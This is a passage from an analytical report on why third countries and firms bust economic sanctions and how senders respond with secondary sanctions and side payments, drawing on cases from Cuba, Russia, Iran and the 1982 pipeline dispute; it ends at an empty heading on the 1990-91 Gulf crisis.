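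A black knight can withdraw, or lose the means to help. Venezuela's oil deliveries to Cuba had already fallen from 90,000 or more barrels a day in 2015 to about 26,500 in 2025. The last cargo left in mid-December 2025 (CTV News, *Clock ticks in Cuba as Trump cuts off Venezuelan oil*), shortly before US forces captured Venezuela's president. No other government has filled the gap, partly because the United States has been stopping ships. By October 2026 it had intercepted 90 shipments of biodiesel bound for Cuba (CBS News, *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba*, 2026). That month Cuba's ambassador in Moscow said that only one tanker of crude had reached the island all year, easing power cuts for about two weeks (Pena, *Cuban Ambassador Reveals Limits of Russian Oil Aid*, 2026, citing a Russian state agency). Mexico's president wanted private firms to resume the oil shipments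 that state companies used to make (South China Morning Post, *Mexican leader seeks to restart oil shipments to Cuba*, 2026).

Early's figures on foreign aid suggest that such withdrawals matter. According to his Cato Unbound essay, when a target's aid rises by about $230 million, US sanctions are about 9% less likely to succeed in any one year and 41% more likely to fail. When aid falls by a similar amount, they are 9% more likely to succeed and 30% less likely to fail. These figures cover all aid to the target, including aid from donors who do not oppose the sanctions, so they measure black knights' assistance only indirectly. Early notes that earlier attempts to link this assistance to the outcome of sanctions gave inconsistent results.

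### India and Russian oil

India's purchases of Russian oil are harder to classify because both price and politics favour them. Russian crude was cheap after 2022 because many Western buyers had left. Indian governments have also long described their foreign policy as one of strategic autonomy, meaning that no other power should choose India's partners for it. India isn't a black knight while its refiners gain from the trade, and the only way to learn whether autonomy also matters is to see whether India keeps buying once the oil is no longer cheap.

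India's imports of Russian crude fell from about 2.8 million barrels a day in July 2026 to 1.65 million in November, according to figures from the data firm Kpler in Prokerala's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026). Kpler attributes the fall to recovering supplies from the Gulf, high freight costs and shrinking discounts on Russian oil.

Whether Russian oil sells at a discount depends on the benchmark. Early in November, sellers were offering Urals, Russia's main export grade, at its steepest discount to Brent in more than three years, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026). But Indian refiners compare Russian oil with Gulf oil. *Мінус 40% від літнього рекорду* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Urals was selling in India above the Dubai benchmark while Iraqi and Saudi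 crude sold below it. Spending is also a poor guide to import volumes. India spent a record €6.4 billion on Russian fossil fuels in October, according to The Hitavada's *India’s Russian oil imports touch record EURO 6.4 bn in October* (2026), yet by Kpler's figures it was importing about a quarter less crude than in July.

Refiners seem to have bought on price, which favours the commercial explanation. Autonomy may still matter, because a government can let refiners buy the cheapest oil and also refuse to order them to stop. If that describes India, an offer of cheaper Gulf oil would cut its purchases from Russia without getting it to join the sanctions, and the purchases would resume once Russian oil was cheaper again.

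### Rivalry, alliance and ideology

Early's dissertation compares political and commercial motives across 76 Cold War sanctions episodes. The table gives the predicted chance that a major power will become an extensive sanctions buster. Early counts politics as favouring sanctions-busting if the state has a defence pact with the target and a rivalry with the sender, and as opposing it if the pact is with the sender and the rivalry with the target. He counts commercial incentives as strong if, among other things, the state has a large, open economy and already trades heavily with the target.

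| | Politics opposes busting | Politics favours busting |
|---|---|---|
| Weak commercial incentives | 1.06% | 1.26% |
| Strong commercial incentives | 21.10% | 24.16% |

Strong commercial incentives raise the chance of sanctions busting about nineteenfold or more, while favourable politics raises it by less than a fifth. This comparison understates the effect of politics, because in Early's main model a pact with either side raises the odds of busting, by a factor of 1.50 for the target and 1.39 for the sender. Replacing a pact with the sender with one with the target therefore leaves the odds almost unchanged.

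Early finds that rivalry with the sender has no significant effect on sanctions-busting, and that great powers were no more likely than weaker states to bust sanctions. Individual cases do fit the rivalry motive. CNAS's *How Harsh U.S. Sanctions Are Advancing Chinese and Russian Interests Abroad* (2020) describes China and Russia offering Venezuela and Iran loans, advanced technology and military training to gain leverage in both countries. An average over many ordinary trading relationships could easily hide a few costly cases like these. Early does find that states under sanctions help one another, and that each additional set of sanctions on either the third state or the target multiplies the odds of busting by 1.20.

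He also finds that sanctions meant to limit a target's military capacity had 1.5 times the odds of producing a sanctions buster as sanctions imposed for other reasons. He attributes this to targets being willing to pay more for help when their security is at stake. This suggests that technology denial, which usually has a military purpose, may also be more prone to sanctions busting.

The evidence is contradictory on whether the target's allies are more likely to defect. Early's odds ratio of 1.50 supports the idea, but Golub, after controlling for normal trade, found no increase among allies during or after the Cold War.

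Case histories support ideology more strongly than any other explanation, but there is almost no statistical evidence for it, because neither Early's model nor Golub's measures ideology in the sense that matters for Cuba. Venezuela is the most persuasive case. It firmly supported sanctions on Cuba in the 1960s and did not become a major trading partner of Cuba until Chávez took office. When a coup briefly removed him in 2002, the new government ordered the state oil company to suspend shipments to Cuba, and Chávez restarted them on his return. Venezuela's economy and location were the same throughout. The Soviet case is less clear, because Moscow ran short of money around the time it gave up Marxism-Leninism.

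An ideological motive can be as specific as a rivalry between two communist powers. In 1965 China agreed to pay Cuba more for sugar than the subsidised Soviet price because it was competing with the Soviet Union for Castro's allegiance. After Castro moved closer to Moscow, China cut its sugar purchases by 200,000 tons and halved its rice exports to Cuba. A sender could exploit such rivalries between patrons, although these cases all concern one target.

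### Sovereignty and hedging

Some governments share the sender's aims but refuse to let it make rules for their firms. In 1996 the US Helms-Burton Act penalised foreign companies that invested in Cuba. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, responded, "don't tell us what to do." The EU passed a Blocking Statute. According to CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, the statute forbids Europeans to comply with the listed American measures, voids foreign judgments based on them and allows European firms to recover damages. European governments later resisted US sanctions on Iran on similar grounds, and the recent Dutch objection to the MATCH Act is similar.

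This principle is difficult to separate from commercial interests. Canadian firms had large investments in Cuban mining, and Early concludes that Canada's interest in Cuba was mainly commercial. But the EU's behaviour suggests that the principle may also have mattered apart from commercial interests. In a tentative 1998 deal, EU governments agreed to press Castro harder on human rights and to deny public loans to companies investing in illegally expropriated property, while the Clinton administration promised to keep waiving the most provocative parts of the act. The European promises depended on Congress repealing one part of the act, which it never did. The act stayed in place, though its harshest provisions went largely unenforced. The EU governments had nonetheless been willing to limit some commercial support in exchange for relief from American claims of authority over their companies.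 No statistical study discussed here tests the sovereignty motive.

A government's objection also doesn't guarantee that its firms will trade. Canada's blocking legislation could not easily force American-owned subsidiaries to deal with Cuba, and Canadian trade with the island fell substantially between 1992 and 1994, after Washington barred those subsidiaries from trading there.

Hedging against dependence on the sender has the least direct evidence. A state that relies on one power for markets, weapons or technology may keep up some trade with that power's adversary, so that it has an alternative if the relationship worsens. In the model, hedging adds to the value of defecting even when the trade earns nothing. It also means that threats can backfire, because each use of the sender's leverage gives third parties more reason to want an alternative. To identify hedging, a researcher would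 need to find a state that keeps buying from a second supplier even when the first is cheaper. India's oil purchases in late 2026 don't meet this test, because its refiners bought from more countries as those countries' oil became more attractive.

### Fear of the target

A government may also defect because it fears what the target will do to it. *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of lecture notes on this research, mentions coercion by the target as a way to win over a third-party government, alongside lobbying and appeals to its commercial interests. Outside observers may not be able to tell whether a government defected out of fear or sympathy, and neither Early nor Golub measures fear directly.

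A state that defects for profit needs an offer that outweighs the profit, but for a frightened state the main obstacle is the target's retaliation (R in the model), which it suffers only if it complies. The sender can lower R by replacing lost markets or supplies, or by promising to retaliate jointly.

A unit of protection also increases the incentive to comply more than a unit of reward does, because an undetected defector keeps the reward, while protection helps only a state that the target is punishing. With the earlier illustrative values, a 0.8 chance that the sender delivers and a 0.5 chance of detection, an extra unit of reward adds 0.4 to the incentive to comply, while an equally reliable unit of protection adds 0.8. A threat from the sender can also make compliance the better choice, but it leaves the state exposed to harm from both the sender and the target.

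Rhodesia's white-minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965, and in December Britain imposed an oil embargo on it. Zambia's government wanted the Rhodesian regime gone, but Zambia was landlocked and depended on Rhodesia for fuel, coal and its main railway to the sea. When Rhodesia cut off Zambia's oil, Britain, Canada and the United States flew fuel in, which let Zambia keep opposing the regime. But an airlift could not replace the railway, and Zambia kept using it until Rhodesia closed the border in 1973. Zambia did not use the railway out of sympathy for the regime, and a reward for stopping would have been of little use without another adequate route.

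### Security ties to the sender

If fear of the target pushes a state to defect, American troops on its territory might hold it back. *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?* summarises a test of this idea from the journal article *With Friends Like These*. The study used the Global Sanctions Database to identify third-party states that traded with targets of US sanctions they had not joined, and compared this trade with US troop levels. It also maps average troop levels from 1990 to 2018. The two-stage analysis estimates how likely a state is to engage in sanctions-busting trade and the dollar value of that trade.

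Larger and longer troop deployments reduced both the likelihood and the value of sanctions busting by the host, but only where the host also had a formal defence pact. Without a pact, deployments had little effect and were sometimes associated with more sanctions busting.

Hosting American air and naval bases gave Spain leverage over the United States in 1964, even though, in Early's account, their 1953 basing agreement fell short of a defence pact. By 1964 Spain's trade with Cuba had grown from $9.9 million in 1962 to $97 million, and included the trucks and machinery that Washington wanted to deny. The United States came close to cutting off $30 million of military aid, but it might have lost the bases by doing so. The Johnson administration accepted a trivial concession, Franco's halt to air-cargo shipments, as compliance. Defense Priorities, an institute sceptical of overseas deployments,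 argues more generally that threats to withdraw troops are not credible and so give Washington little influence over hosts.

The troop study seems to conflict with the finding that US allies trade more than normal with sanctioned states. Both can be true if a pact alone protects a state that defects, while a pact combined with a large garrison gives it more to lose or makes cooperation routine. Selection could also explain the troop study's result, because the United States may keep its largest garrisons in allied countries whose governments already share its aims. The Cold War record is another reason for caution, because Britain, Japan and West Germany all had defence pacts and large American garrisons but were among the most prolific sanctions busters in Early's data.

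## Secondary sanctions

A secondary sanction penalises a firm, bank or government in a third country for dealing with the target. The sender usually has no legal authority over the third party, so it threatens to withhold something the third party needs, most often access to the sender's banks. In the model this is F, the penalty for defecting, but it normally falls on a company and affects the government only indirectly.

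Secondary sanctions can target foreign firms even when their conduct has no link to the sender's country. According to Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024), a US order of December 2023 targets conduct that takes place entirely outside the United States. Primary sanctions bind the sender's own citizens and firms, but they can also reach foreign firms through a link to the sender. If a French bank clears a dollar payment for an Iranian customer through New York, the money passes through an American bank, and US prosecutors can charge the French bank. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 over payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba and paid almost $9 billion. The foreign direct product rule relies on a similar link through American technology.

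Secondary sanctions can threaten a company with losses far larger than anything it earns from the target, and they work on rich countries too. Threats to cut off foreign aid, which the United States made to its partners in CoCom's early years, work only on governments that receive aid, and those governments stand to lose only the aid.

Tariffs on a whole country are a blunter form of secondary sanction. In 2025 President Trump put an extra tariff on Indian goods for as long as India kept importing Russian oil. *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, 2025) cites an estimate that Indian companies had saved at least $17 billion by buying discounted Russian oil since early 2022, and calculates that a 25% tariff could cost India more than $22 billion a year. India had not cut its purchases when Hilgenstock wrote. One likely reason is that refiners kept the savings while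 exporters of other goods paid the tariff, whereas a threat to a refiner's own bank would hurt the company that saves money on the oil.

### Why banks give in

The United States can't order a foreign bank to drop a Russian customer, but it can forbid American banks to deal with that foreign bank. Kenyon, in *Secondary Sanctions*, describes the result as a forced choice between the sanctioned customer and American ones. Suppose a bank in Istanbul earns $5 million a year from Russian business and $400 million from business that needs dollars. It does better to drop its Russian business if it thinks the yearly chance of losing its dollar accounts is above 1.25%. A small bank on China's northern border that earned $5 million from Russia but only $2 million from dollar business would keep its Russian customers even if it knew it would be penalized.

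Large banks often go further than the rules require. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) notes that the 2023 order covers banks that unknowingly handle a forbidden transaction, so a careful bank will refuse some legal business. The economist Elina Rybakova, quoted in Kasyanchuk's *Secondary sanctions & Russia’s falling imports*, says that frightened banks stay well clear of the red line and that banks are much more vulnerable than ordinary companies.

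Firms often comply with secondary sanctions even when their governments do not. A government considers principle, export earnings and its relations with the target, while a bank considers its own finances. A government that opposes the sanctions can decline to enforce them, but it can't easily make a bank process a payment, and any fine it imposes for obeying Washington would probably cost the bank less than losing access to dollars. The sanctioning country can therefore stop some of the trade without persuading the government.

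### The 1982 Soviet gas pipeline

In December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The Soviets were building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European manufacturers held many of the contracts, and several were making turbines with General Electric parts or designs. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms working under American licences, even if they had already signed contracts.

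This was technically a primary sanction with foreign reach, because it applied to European firms through an American licence or parent company. It still forced them to choose between their contracts and American goods and technology, which Washington threatened to cut off. Their governments wanted the gas and the jobs, and told the firms to carry on. Britain used a 1980 law that lets ministers forbid compliance with foreign trade orders. France ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. West Germany and Italy also backed their manufacturers.

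After the firms shipped, the US Commerce Department banned exports of American equipment and technology to several of them, including Dresser-France, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, and the pipeline went ahead. Washington had spent five months in open conflict with its four largest European allies and gained little more than a loosely worded understanding about East–West trade. American companies also lost orders. The United States was selling grain to the Soviet Union at the time, which made it harder to ask Europeans to give up their own sales.

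The penalty was narrower than later ones because losing General Electric's parts would hurt a firm's turbine business, while losing access to dollars would hurt everything it did. The four governments also acted at about the same time, so no firm had to defy Washington alone. The MATCH Act, also aimed at allied manufacturers, resembles this dispute more than it resembles the later threats to banks.

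### Iranian oil from 2012 to 2015

A US law signed on the last day of 2011 threatened foreign banks with the loss of their American accounts if they handled significant payments involving Iran's central bank, which collected much of the country's oil money. The law gave a country's banks a 180-day exception if the country significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian crude, and further cuts could renew it. Japan and ten EU countries received exceptions in March 2012, and India, South Korea, Turkey and China received them by the end of June.

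According to Moneyness (2024), a blog on monetary economics, Iran's oil exports halved after the 2012 measures, rose sharply when Washington lifted them in 2016, and collapsed again after it restored them in 2018. The timing is good evidence that the sanctions mattered. But the 2012 fall probably overstates the effect of the threat to banks, because the EU also banned imports of Iranian oil that year and stopped its insurers from covering tankers that carried it.

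The exceptions combined a threat with a reward. In the model's terms, a buyer that cut its purchases avoided F and also kept a permit to buy the rest. The reward cost Washington no money, and it gave importers such as India and South Korea time to find other suppliers. Purchases were fairly easy to detect because oil travels in large tankers and importing countries publish trade figures. Chips are harder to track, so renewable exceptions would be harder to administer for them.

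In return for this cooperation, the United States accepted large continuing sales. It rarely had to punish anyone. In July 2012 the Treasury cut off Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank with little dollar business, which later became one of Iran's main channels for payments from China. Evasion also started quickly in Turkey, where the state-owned bank Halkbank used forged documents to keep Iranian money moving.

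### European firms and Iran after 2018

In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and began restoring its sanctions. The EU stayed in the agreement and wanted trade to continue, since trade was Iran's main reward for limiting its nuclear programme. In August the EU extended its blocking statute, which bans European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, to the restored ones. Hilgenstock reports that the companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the dollar.

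The EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, was weak partly because a company can give another reason for leaving. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German telecoms company that had ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, a sanctioned Iranian bank. The court held that a European company may end such a contract without giving a reason. If the evidence suggests that American sanctions were the real reason, the company has to prove otherwise, but the court also told judges to consider whether a penalty would cost the company too much.

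France, Germany and Britain tried another approach in January 2019 by setting up a payment channel called INSTEX. A European firm that sold medicine to Iran would be paid by a European firm that had bought something from Iran, so no payment would pass between Europe and Iran or involve dollars. But by then Europe had almost stopped buying Iranian oil, so there were few purchases to match against the sales. Washington also threatened companies that took part, according to Golub. CSIS records a first transaction in March 2020 and only a handful afterwards, before the channel closed in 2023.

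Golub doubted that the United States would punish governments over Iran, because Iran's largest oil customers were also American partners on other important issues. That doubt was reasonable for governments, but a company could still lose its own accounts. The sanctions did Washington little short-term harm apart from the resentment of three allies. The longer-term harm was that they gave European governments a reason to look for ways to avoid using the dollar.

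A second pipeline dispute followed in December 2019, when Congress ordered sanctions on ships laying Nord Stream 2, which was to bring Russian gas to Germany. Hilgenstock notes that Allseas, a Swiss-based company laying the pipe, stopped almost overnight. The manufacturers in 1982 had kept working under similar pressure, but Allseas had no government ordering it to continue and risked losing access to the American financial system. Russia completed the pipeline after a significant delay.

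### The December 2023 order on foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allowed the Treasury to cut off foreign banks that handled transactions for Russia's defence industry. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an "unmistakable message" to anyone supporting the war effort (Tandon 2023, *U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine*). The order at first covered dealings with about 1,200 blacklisted Russian names and trade in certain military goods, and Koning (2024) notes that foreign banks could still serve Russians who were not on the list. In June 2024 the Treasury extended the threat to foreign banks that dealt with anyone under its primary sanctions on Russia, including most of the large Russian banks.

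Banks reacted within weeks. Turkish banks delayed or refused payments, and Cyprus Mail's *Turkish-Russian trade hit by fresh US sanctions threat* (2024) reports disruption to payments for Russian oil, which the order did not explicitly cover. Several large Chinese banks stopped taking yuan payments from Russian firms, according to *Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. In August 2024 banks in the United Arab Emirates were rejecting payments for Chinese electronics when the final customer was Russian, according to Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński's *Russia's weak spot*. The evidence for the Emirates concerns payments and is less informative about how far exports of goods fell.

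The table shows how trade changed. The Turkish figure comes from Daily Sabah. The Chinese figures come from Kasyanchuk up to April and from Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński for August. The totals are Bank of Russia estimates reported in Re: Russia's *Cars, Intermediaries, and Defectors* (2024).

| Trade with Russia in 2024 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Turkish exports, January | −39% |
| Chinese exports, January and February | +12.5% |
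| Chinese exports, March | −14.2% |
| Chinese exports, April | −13% |
| Chinese exports, August | +10% |
| Russia's imports from all countries, first half | about −10% |
| Russia's imports from all countries, third quarter | about level |

Trade with China therefore recovered within a few months, and Russia's total imports recovered in about half a year. Turkey's exports did not recover as fully. They were about 20% lower over the first seven months of 2024 and still below the year-earlier level in the third quarter.

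The order's share of the fall is uncertain. Bank of Russia researchers, cited in Interfax's *Problems with trade settlements that stunt imports are benefiting ruble* (2024), thought that weak imports in the spring reflected payment problems rather than weaker demand. The bank has also pointed to high interest rates, large stocks of goods and a weak rouble. Re: Russia considers the exchange rate the main influence on imports over this period and payment difficulties another key cause. It reports that Europe accounted for $5.5 billion of the roughly $14 billion fall in imports in the first half of 2024. European sellers were already under their own governments' sanctions, so the threat to third-country banks probably explains little of the fall in imports from Europe.

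The figures somewhat overstate the recovery. Chinese firms rushed vehicles over the border in September 2024, before Russia raised a fee on imported cars on 1 October. Re: Russia estimates that this added more than $1 billion to that month's imports. Without it, third-quarter imports would have been slightly lower than a year earlier.

Trade in the goods the coalition most wanted to withhold also seems to have fallen. BOFIT's *Sanctions on Russia further tightened in June* (2024) used the export records of 97 countries and found that Russia's imports of many high-priority goods had begun to fall as monitoring tightened. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński see signs that China sold fewer lathes, machining centres and heavy trucks. CSIS, more cautiously, finds that exports of sensitive goods through intermediary countries declined but that the timing matches particular American sanctions only loosely,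 and India's exports rose as Turkey's fell.

The order also needed very little enforcement, and Hilgenstock writes that the threat was enough. Ukrainska Pravda (2025) reports that in January 2025 the Treasury put blocking sanctions on Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, accusing it of making payments for a bank that serves Russia's defence industry, so Hilgenstock's claim that the United States had taken no enforcement action in almost two years is not quite right. In Kasyanchuk's data for early 2024, Kyrgyzstan's exports to Russia rose slightly while those of Turkey, Hong Kong and Kazakhstan fell.

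### What replaced the lost channels

Much of the business that large banks dropped moved to smaller ones. Small Chinese banks with no other international business took a larger share, and Russian firms opened accounts with banks near the border. Tom Keatinge, a financial-crime researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, calls this a "burner bank strategy" in Radio Free Europe's *China In Eurasia Briefing*. If Washington sanctions a bank that handles only Russian business, it does little other damage, much as when it sanctioned Bank of Kunlun a decade earlier. These banks were slow, however, with an average processing time of 18 days according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia dumping the dollar for the yuan is an imperfect sanctions fix*.

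Payment agents took over much of the rest. A Russian importer gives the agent roubles plus a commission, and the agent pays the Chinese supplier from a foreign account, apparently using export earnings that Russian energy companies kept abroad. The roubles stay in Russia, and the Chinese bank sees a payment from a company with no obvious link to Russia. These agents handled less than 20% of Russia's cross-border payments in early summer 2024 and up to 80% by the autumn, according to Russia Matters' *The Rise of Russia's Foreign Trade Middlemen* (2024). Re: Russia puts the commission at 4–5%, while The Standard's *China Track bank netting system shields Russia-China trade from Western eyes* reports up to 12% at other times.

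The Standard also describes a netting system called the China Track, which large Russian banks set up to offset the debts that traders in the two countries owe each other. If Russian importers owe Chinese suppliers 10 billion yuan and Chinese importers owe Russian exporters 11 billion, the system can pay the suppliers with the Chinese importers' money, and only 1 billion has to cross the border. By April 2025 it was clearing payments once a week, and a banker involved told Reuters that money normally arrived within two days (Asia Financial carried the report). INSTEX worked on the same principle and failed because so little trade flowed in one direction. China and Russia traded a record $245 billion in 2024, with plenty of debts on both sides to offset.

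The banks remained cautious despite these channels. In June 2026 a senior executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, complained that payments to China needed extra intermediary banks, which often rejected them without explanation (Ma, 2026, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*). Russian imports fell 13% in February 2025, after new American sanctions on Gazprombank and more than fifty other institutions, according to Bank of Russia data reported in The Odessa Journal's *The Central Bank has recorded a dramatic decline*. But the car fee also affected imports that month. BOFIT's *While China’s car exports to Russia collapse, other exports continue to grow* (2025) found that Chinese exports to Russia fell 9% in the first half of 2025 but rose 4% excluding vehicles.

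Higher prices lasted longer than the shortage. A BOFIT study, summarised in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. The study covers the whole sanctions campaign, so its figures can't isolate the effect of the 2023 order. Higher prices reduce how much Russia can buy if its budget for these goods is limited, but they also attract new sellers by raising profits.

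A sender can try to target its threats so that they reduce the profits from evasion as well as raise its costs. *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) simulates trade between the sanctioning countries, Russia and the rest of the world, where some firms re-export banned goods. It compares two sets of secondary sanctions that raise re-exporters' costs by the same average amount. If the increase is uniform, the weakest intermediaries close, but the average price of the goods and the average profit of the surviving firms barely change. If the increase falls mainly on high-technology goods, prices rise, Russia imports less of them and average profits fall. In the same model, widening the export bans without strengthening secondary sanctions raises the share of banned products that reach Russia by re-export from 67.7% to 76.2%. The simulation shows how these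 incentives interact, but it doesn't measure what American threats achieved.

### Whether punishment deters

The most direct evidence that punishment works concerns the sanctioning state's own firms. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson 2022) finds that American trade with sanctioned countries fell after the US Treasury's sanctions office penalized American or foreign violators between 2003 and 2015. However, American firms are easier to deter than foreign firms because they are subject to American law, the Treasury can fine them directly, and no government tells them to ignore it.

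In *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, a follow-up covering the same years, Early and Peterson (2024) find that trade between third countries and the targets also fell significantly after American penalties. Trade fell even when the penalised company came from neither country, which suggests that firms become more careful when they see others penalised.

The penalties in these studies were mostly fines for breaking primary sanctions, so the results don't show how firms respond when Washington has no jurisdiction and can only threaten to cut them off. The data also end before the measures of 2018 and 2023. The United States may punish more violators when it is pressing foreign governments in other ways, and that pressure could explain some of the fall in trade. Neither study tests whether a government becomes stricter after its firms are penalized,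 which is the question that matters most for defection by states.

Sanctions on oil tankers offer a comparison that involves third parties. By late October 2025 the EU had sanctioned 526 tankers that carried Russian oil, Britain 519 and the United States 215, with only 152 on all three lists. Hilgenstock reports that American listings disrupted the ships more than European listings, which carried no threat of secondary sanctions. Port operators and refineries could comply cheaply by using another tanker. The United States may have chosen different kinds of ships, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the threat of secondary sanctions matters more than the listing itself.

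Olson (2026), in *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action*, argues that the Treasury gets more deterrence from punishing a few well-known firms than from pursuing many small ones. That is plausible for large banks, which read about each other's fines, but such penalties will do less to deter a newly registered trading company that its owner can easily abandon.

### Resentment, substitutes and threats too costly to carry out

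Allies resent secondary sanctions, and the EU regards them as a breach of international law. The recent American campaign against Cuba shows how these sanctions can hurt allies. CSIS counted 55 people and entities sanctioned under an order of May 2026, including a joint venture between Canadian and Cuban interests. Euro-area suppliers sold Cuba an average of $463 million of sensitive goods a year between 2021 and 2025, more than China did. If the EU extends its blocking statute to the new order, European firms may have to break either American or European rules.

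The EU objects to secondary sanctions but has built similar tools. Since June 2023 it has been able to ban sales of certain goods to third-country companies that help Russia evade sanctions. In July 2025 it gave itself the power to cut off foreign banks, and in October it extended its port sanctions to ports outside Russia. Hilgenstock, who wants Europe to go further, notes that listing a third-country company still takes a unanimous vote. European governments seem to mind secondary sanctions less when they share the goal. A sender that first consults its allies on the goal can expect less resentment than one that relies on threats instead.

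A more serious objection is that each use of the threat encourages other countries to reduce their dependence on the sender. The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model this in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a dominant country can demand concessions worth up to what others would lose if it cut them off. Other countries foresee these demands and can reduce their dependence, for instance by supporting a domestic payment system that works less well. They give up some of the gains from trade in return for security, which is more worthwhile the more the dominant country is likely to demand. Because a payment system is more useful the more people use it, each country that leaves the dollar system makes it a little less useful to those that remain. Countries acting separately can therefore split the system more than any of them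 would want.

The dominant country's power falls faster than its market share. In a standard model, the loss from a cut-off is proportional to log(1/(1 − s)), where s is the dominant country's share of supply. This logarithm is about 3.0 at a share of 95% and about 1.6 at 80%. Losing those 15 points of market share would reduce the dominant country's power by nearly half, so an alternative to the dollar could matter long before it rivals the dollar.

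Some evidence suggests that Washington has already lost much of its hold over lending to one target, Russia. *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025) finds that the dollar's share of international bank claims on Russia fell from 65% to 25% between 2014 and 2021, after the first Western sanctions, while the euro's share rose from 20% to 45%. Those sanctions did not restrict any particular currency. The coalition lost less than Washington did, because the two currencies together still accounted for 70% of claims, down from 85%. Newer payment channels lie outside the coalition altogether. CSIS reports that China's cross-border payment system now handles more than $100 billion a day.

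In March 2022, the EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, find that EU exports to Russia then fell by 24% and Chinese exports by less than 5%. They also find that the use of yuan and other non-Western currencies weakened the effect on Russia's trade outside the West.

Yet paying in yuan doesn't protect the bank that handles a forbidden payment, because secondary sanctions put its whole dollar business at risk whatever the currency. That explains why Chinese banks were still rejecting Russian payments in 2026, after the two countries had moved most of their trade into yuan and roubles. An alternative currency helps most when the bank doesn't need dollars at all, but such banks, like the small ones on the Chinese border, have limited capacity.

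Some threats are also too damaging to American interests to carry out. Sanctions on a major Chinese bank could leave American companies unable to pay Chinese factories, according to Deccan Herald's *Why haven’t sanctions stopped Russia?*. In the same article, Edward Fishman, a former US Treasury official, asks whether Washington wants to strain its relations with China or the Emirates. The largest banks were still among the quickest to retreat after the 2023 order, because their managers couldn't be sure that Washington would spare them to protect the wider economy, and Russian business was worth too little to justify the gamble.

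Third parties can also threaten to retaliate against the sender. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to answer economic pressure with tariffs, limits on access to public contracts and other restrictions. Unlike the blocking statute, this instrument targets the country applying the pressure, which should in principle lower k, the chance that the sender imposes its penalty. It is slow, because EU governments must first agree by a qualified majority that coercion has taken place.

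China's defences go further. Rules its commerce ministry issued in January 2021 let it forbid compliance with foreign sanctions it considers unjustified, and a law of June 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who help carry out foreign sanctions against them. When China is the target, a foreign company that obeys Washington may therefore be sued in China as well as lose Chinese customers. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński attribute the retreat of large Chinese banks partly to how small the Russian market is for them. For many companies in Malaysia or the Netherlands, the Chinese market is a large part of their business, so the same threat from Washington would have to outweigh a much larger loss.

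## Side payments and the organisations that make them hold

When threats are not enough, the sender can also offer side payments. A side payment is a benefit that a state receives in return for cooperating and that cooperation itself would not produce.

Governments have used four kinds of side payment. Compensation makes up for what a state loses by complying, such as the fees from a pipeline it has closed. A payment for support goes beyond compensation and buys the participation of a state with little interest of its own in the campaign. An exemption lets a state continue part of the trade that the coalition forbids. Linkage settles an unrelated matter in the state's favour, such as a debt or a defence agreement.

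Much of the evidence comes from military coalitions, where a leading state recruits others to send troops. In *Buying Allies*, Henke (2019) divides the payments in these coalitions into deployment subsidies, which cover the costs of taking part, and political side deals, which are unrelated to those costs. She notes that the two can be hard to tell apart, partly because governments can spend the proceeds of a side deal on their troops.

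### How the form of a payment affects cooperation

In the compliance model, the state with a 0.5 chance of detection fell 1.2 units short of complying (12.8 against 14). The table shows how large different payments would have to be to close that gap if the sender keeps its promises 80% of the time.

| Form of payment | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the target's retaliation | 1.5 units |
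| Regular payment that stops if the sender detects defection | 3 units |
| Payment in advance that the sender can't take back | No amount is enough |
| Exemption for part of the trade | 12% of the profit from defecting |

Compensation for retaliation, like protection from it, does more to keep a state in the coalition than a regular payment of the same size, because a secret defector gains nothing from it. A state keeps money paid in advance whatever it does next, so that money can't affect a decision the state makes again every month. It can still buy a single visible act, such as opening an air base, if the sender withholds part of it until the planes land. An exemption costs the sender no money, but the target receives whatever goods move under it.

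One difficulty in applying the military cases to technology denial is that sending a battalion is a single act that everyone can see, whereas a government and its firms have to keep a promise to withhold a technology for years.

### The Gulf crisis of 1990–91

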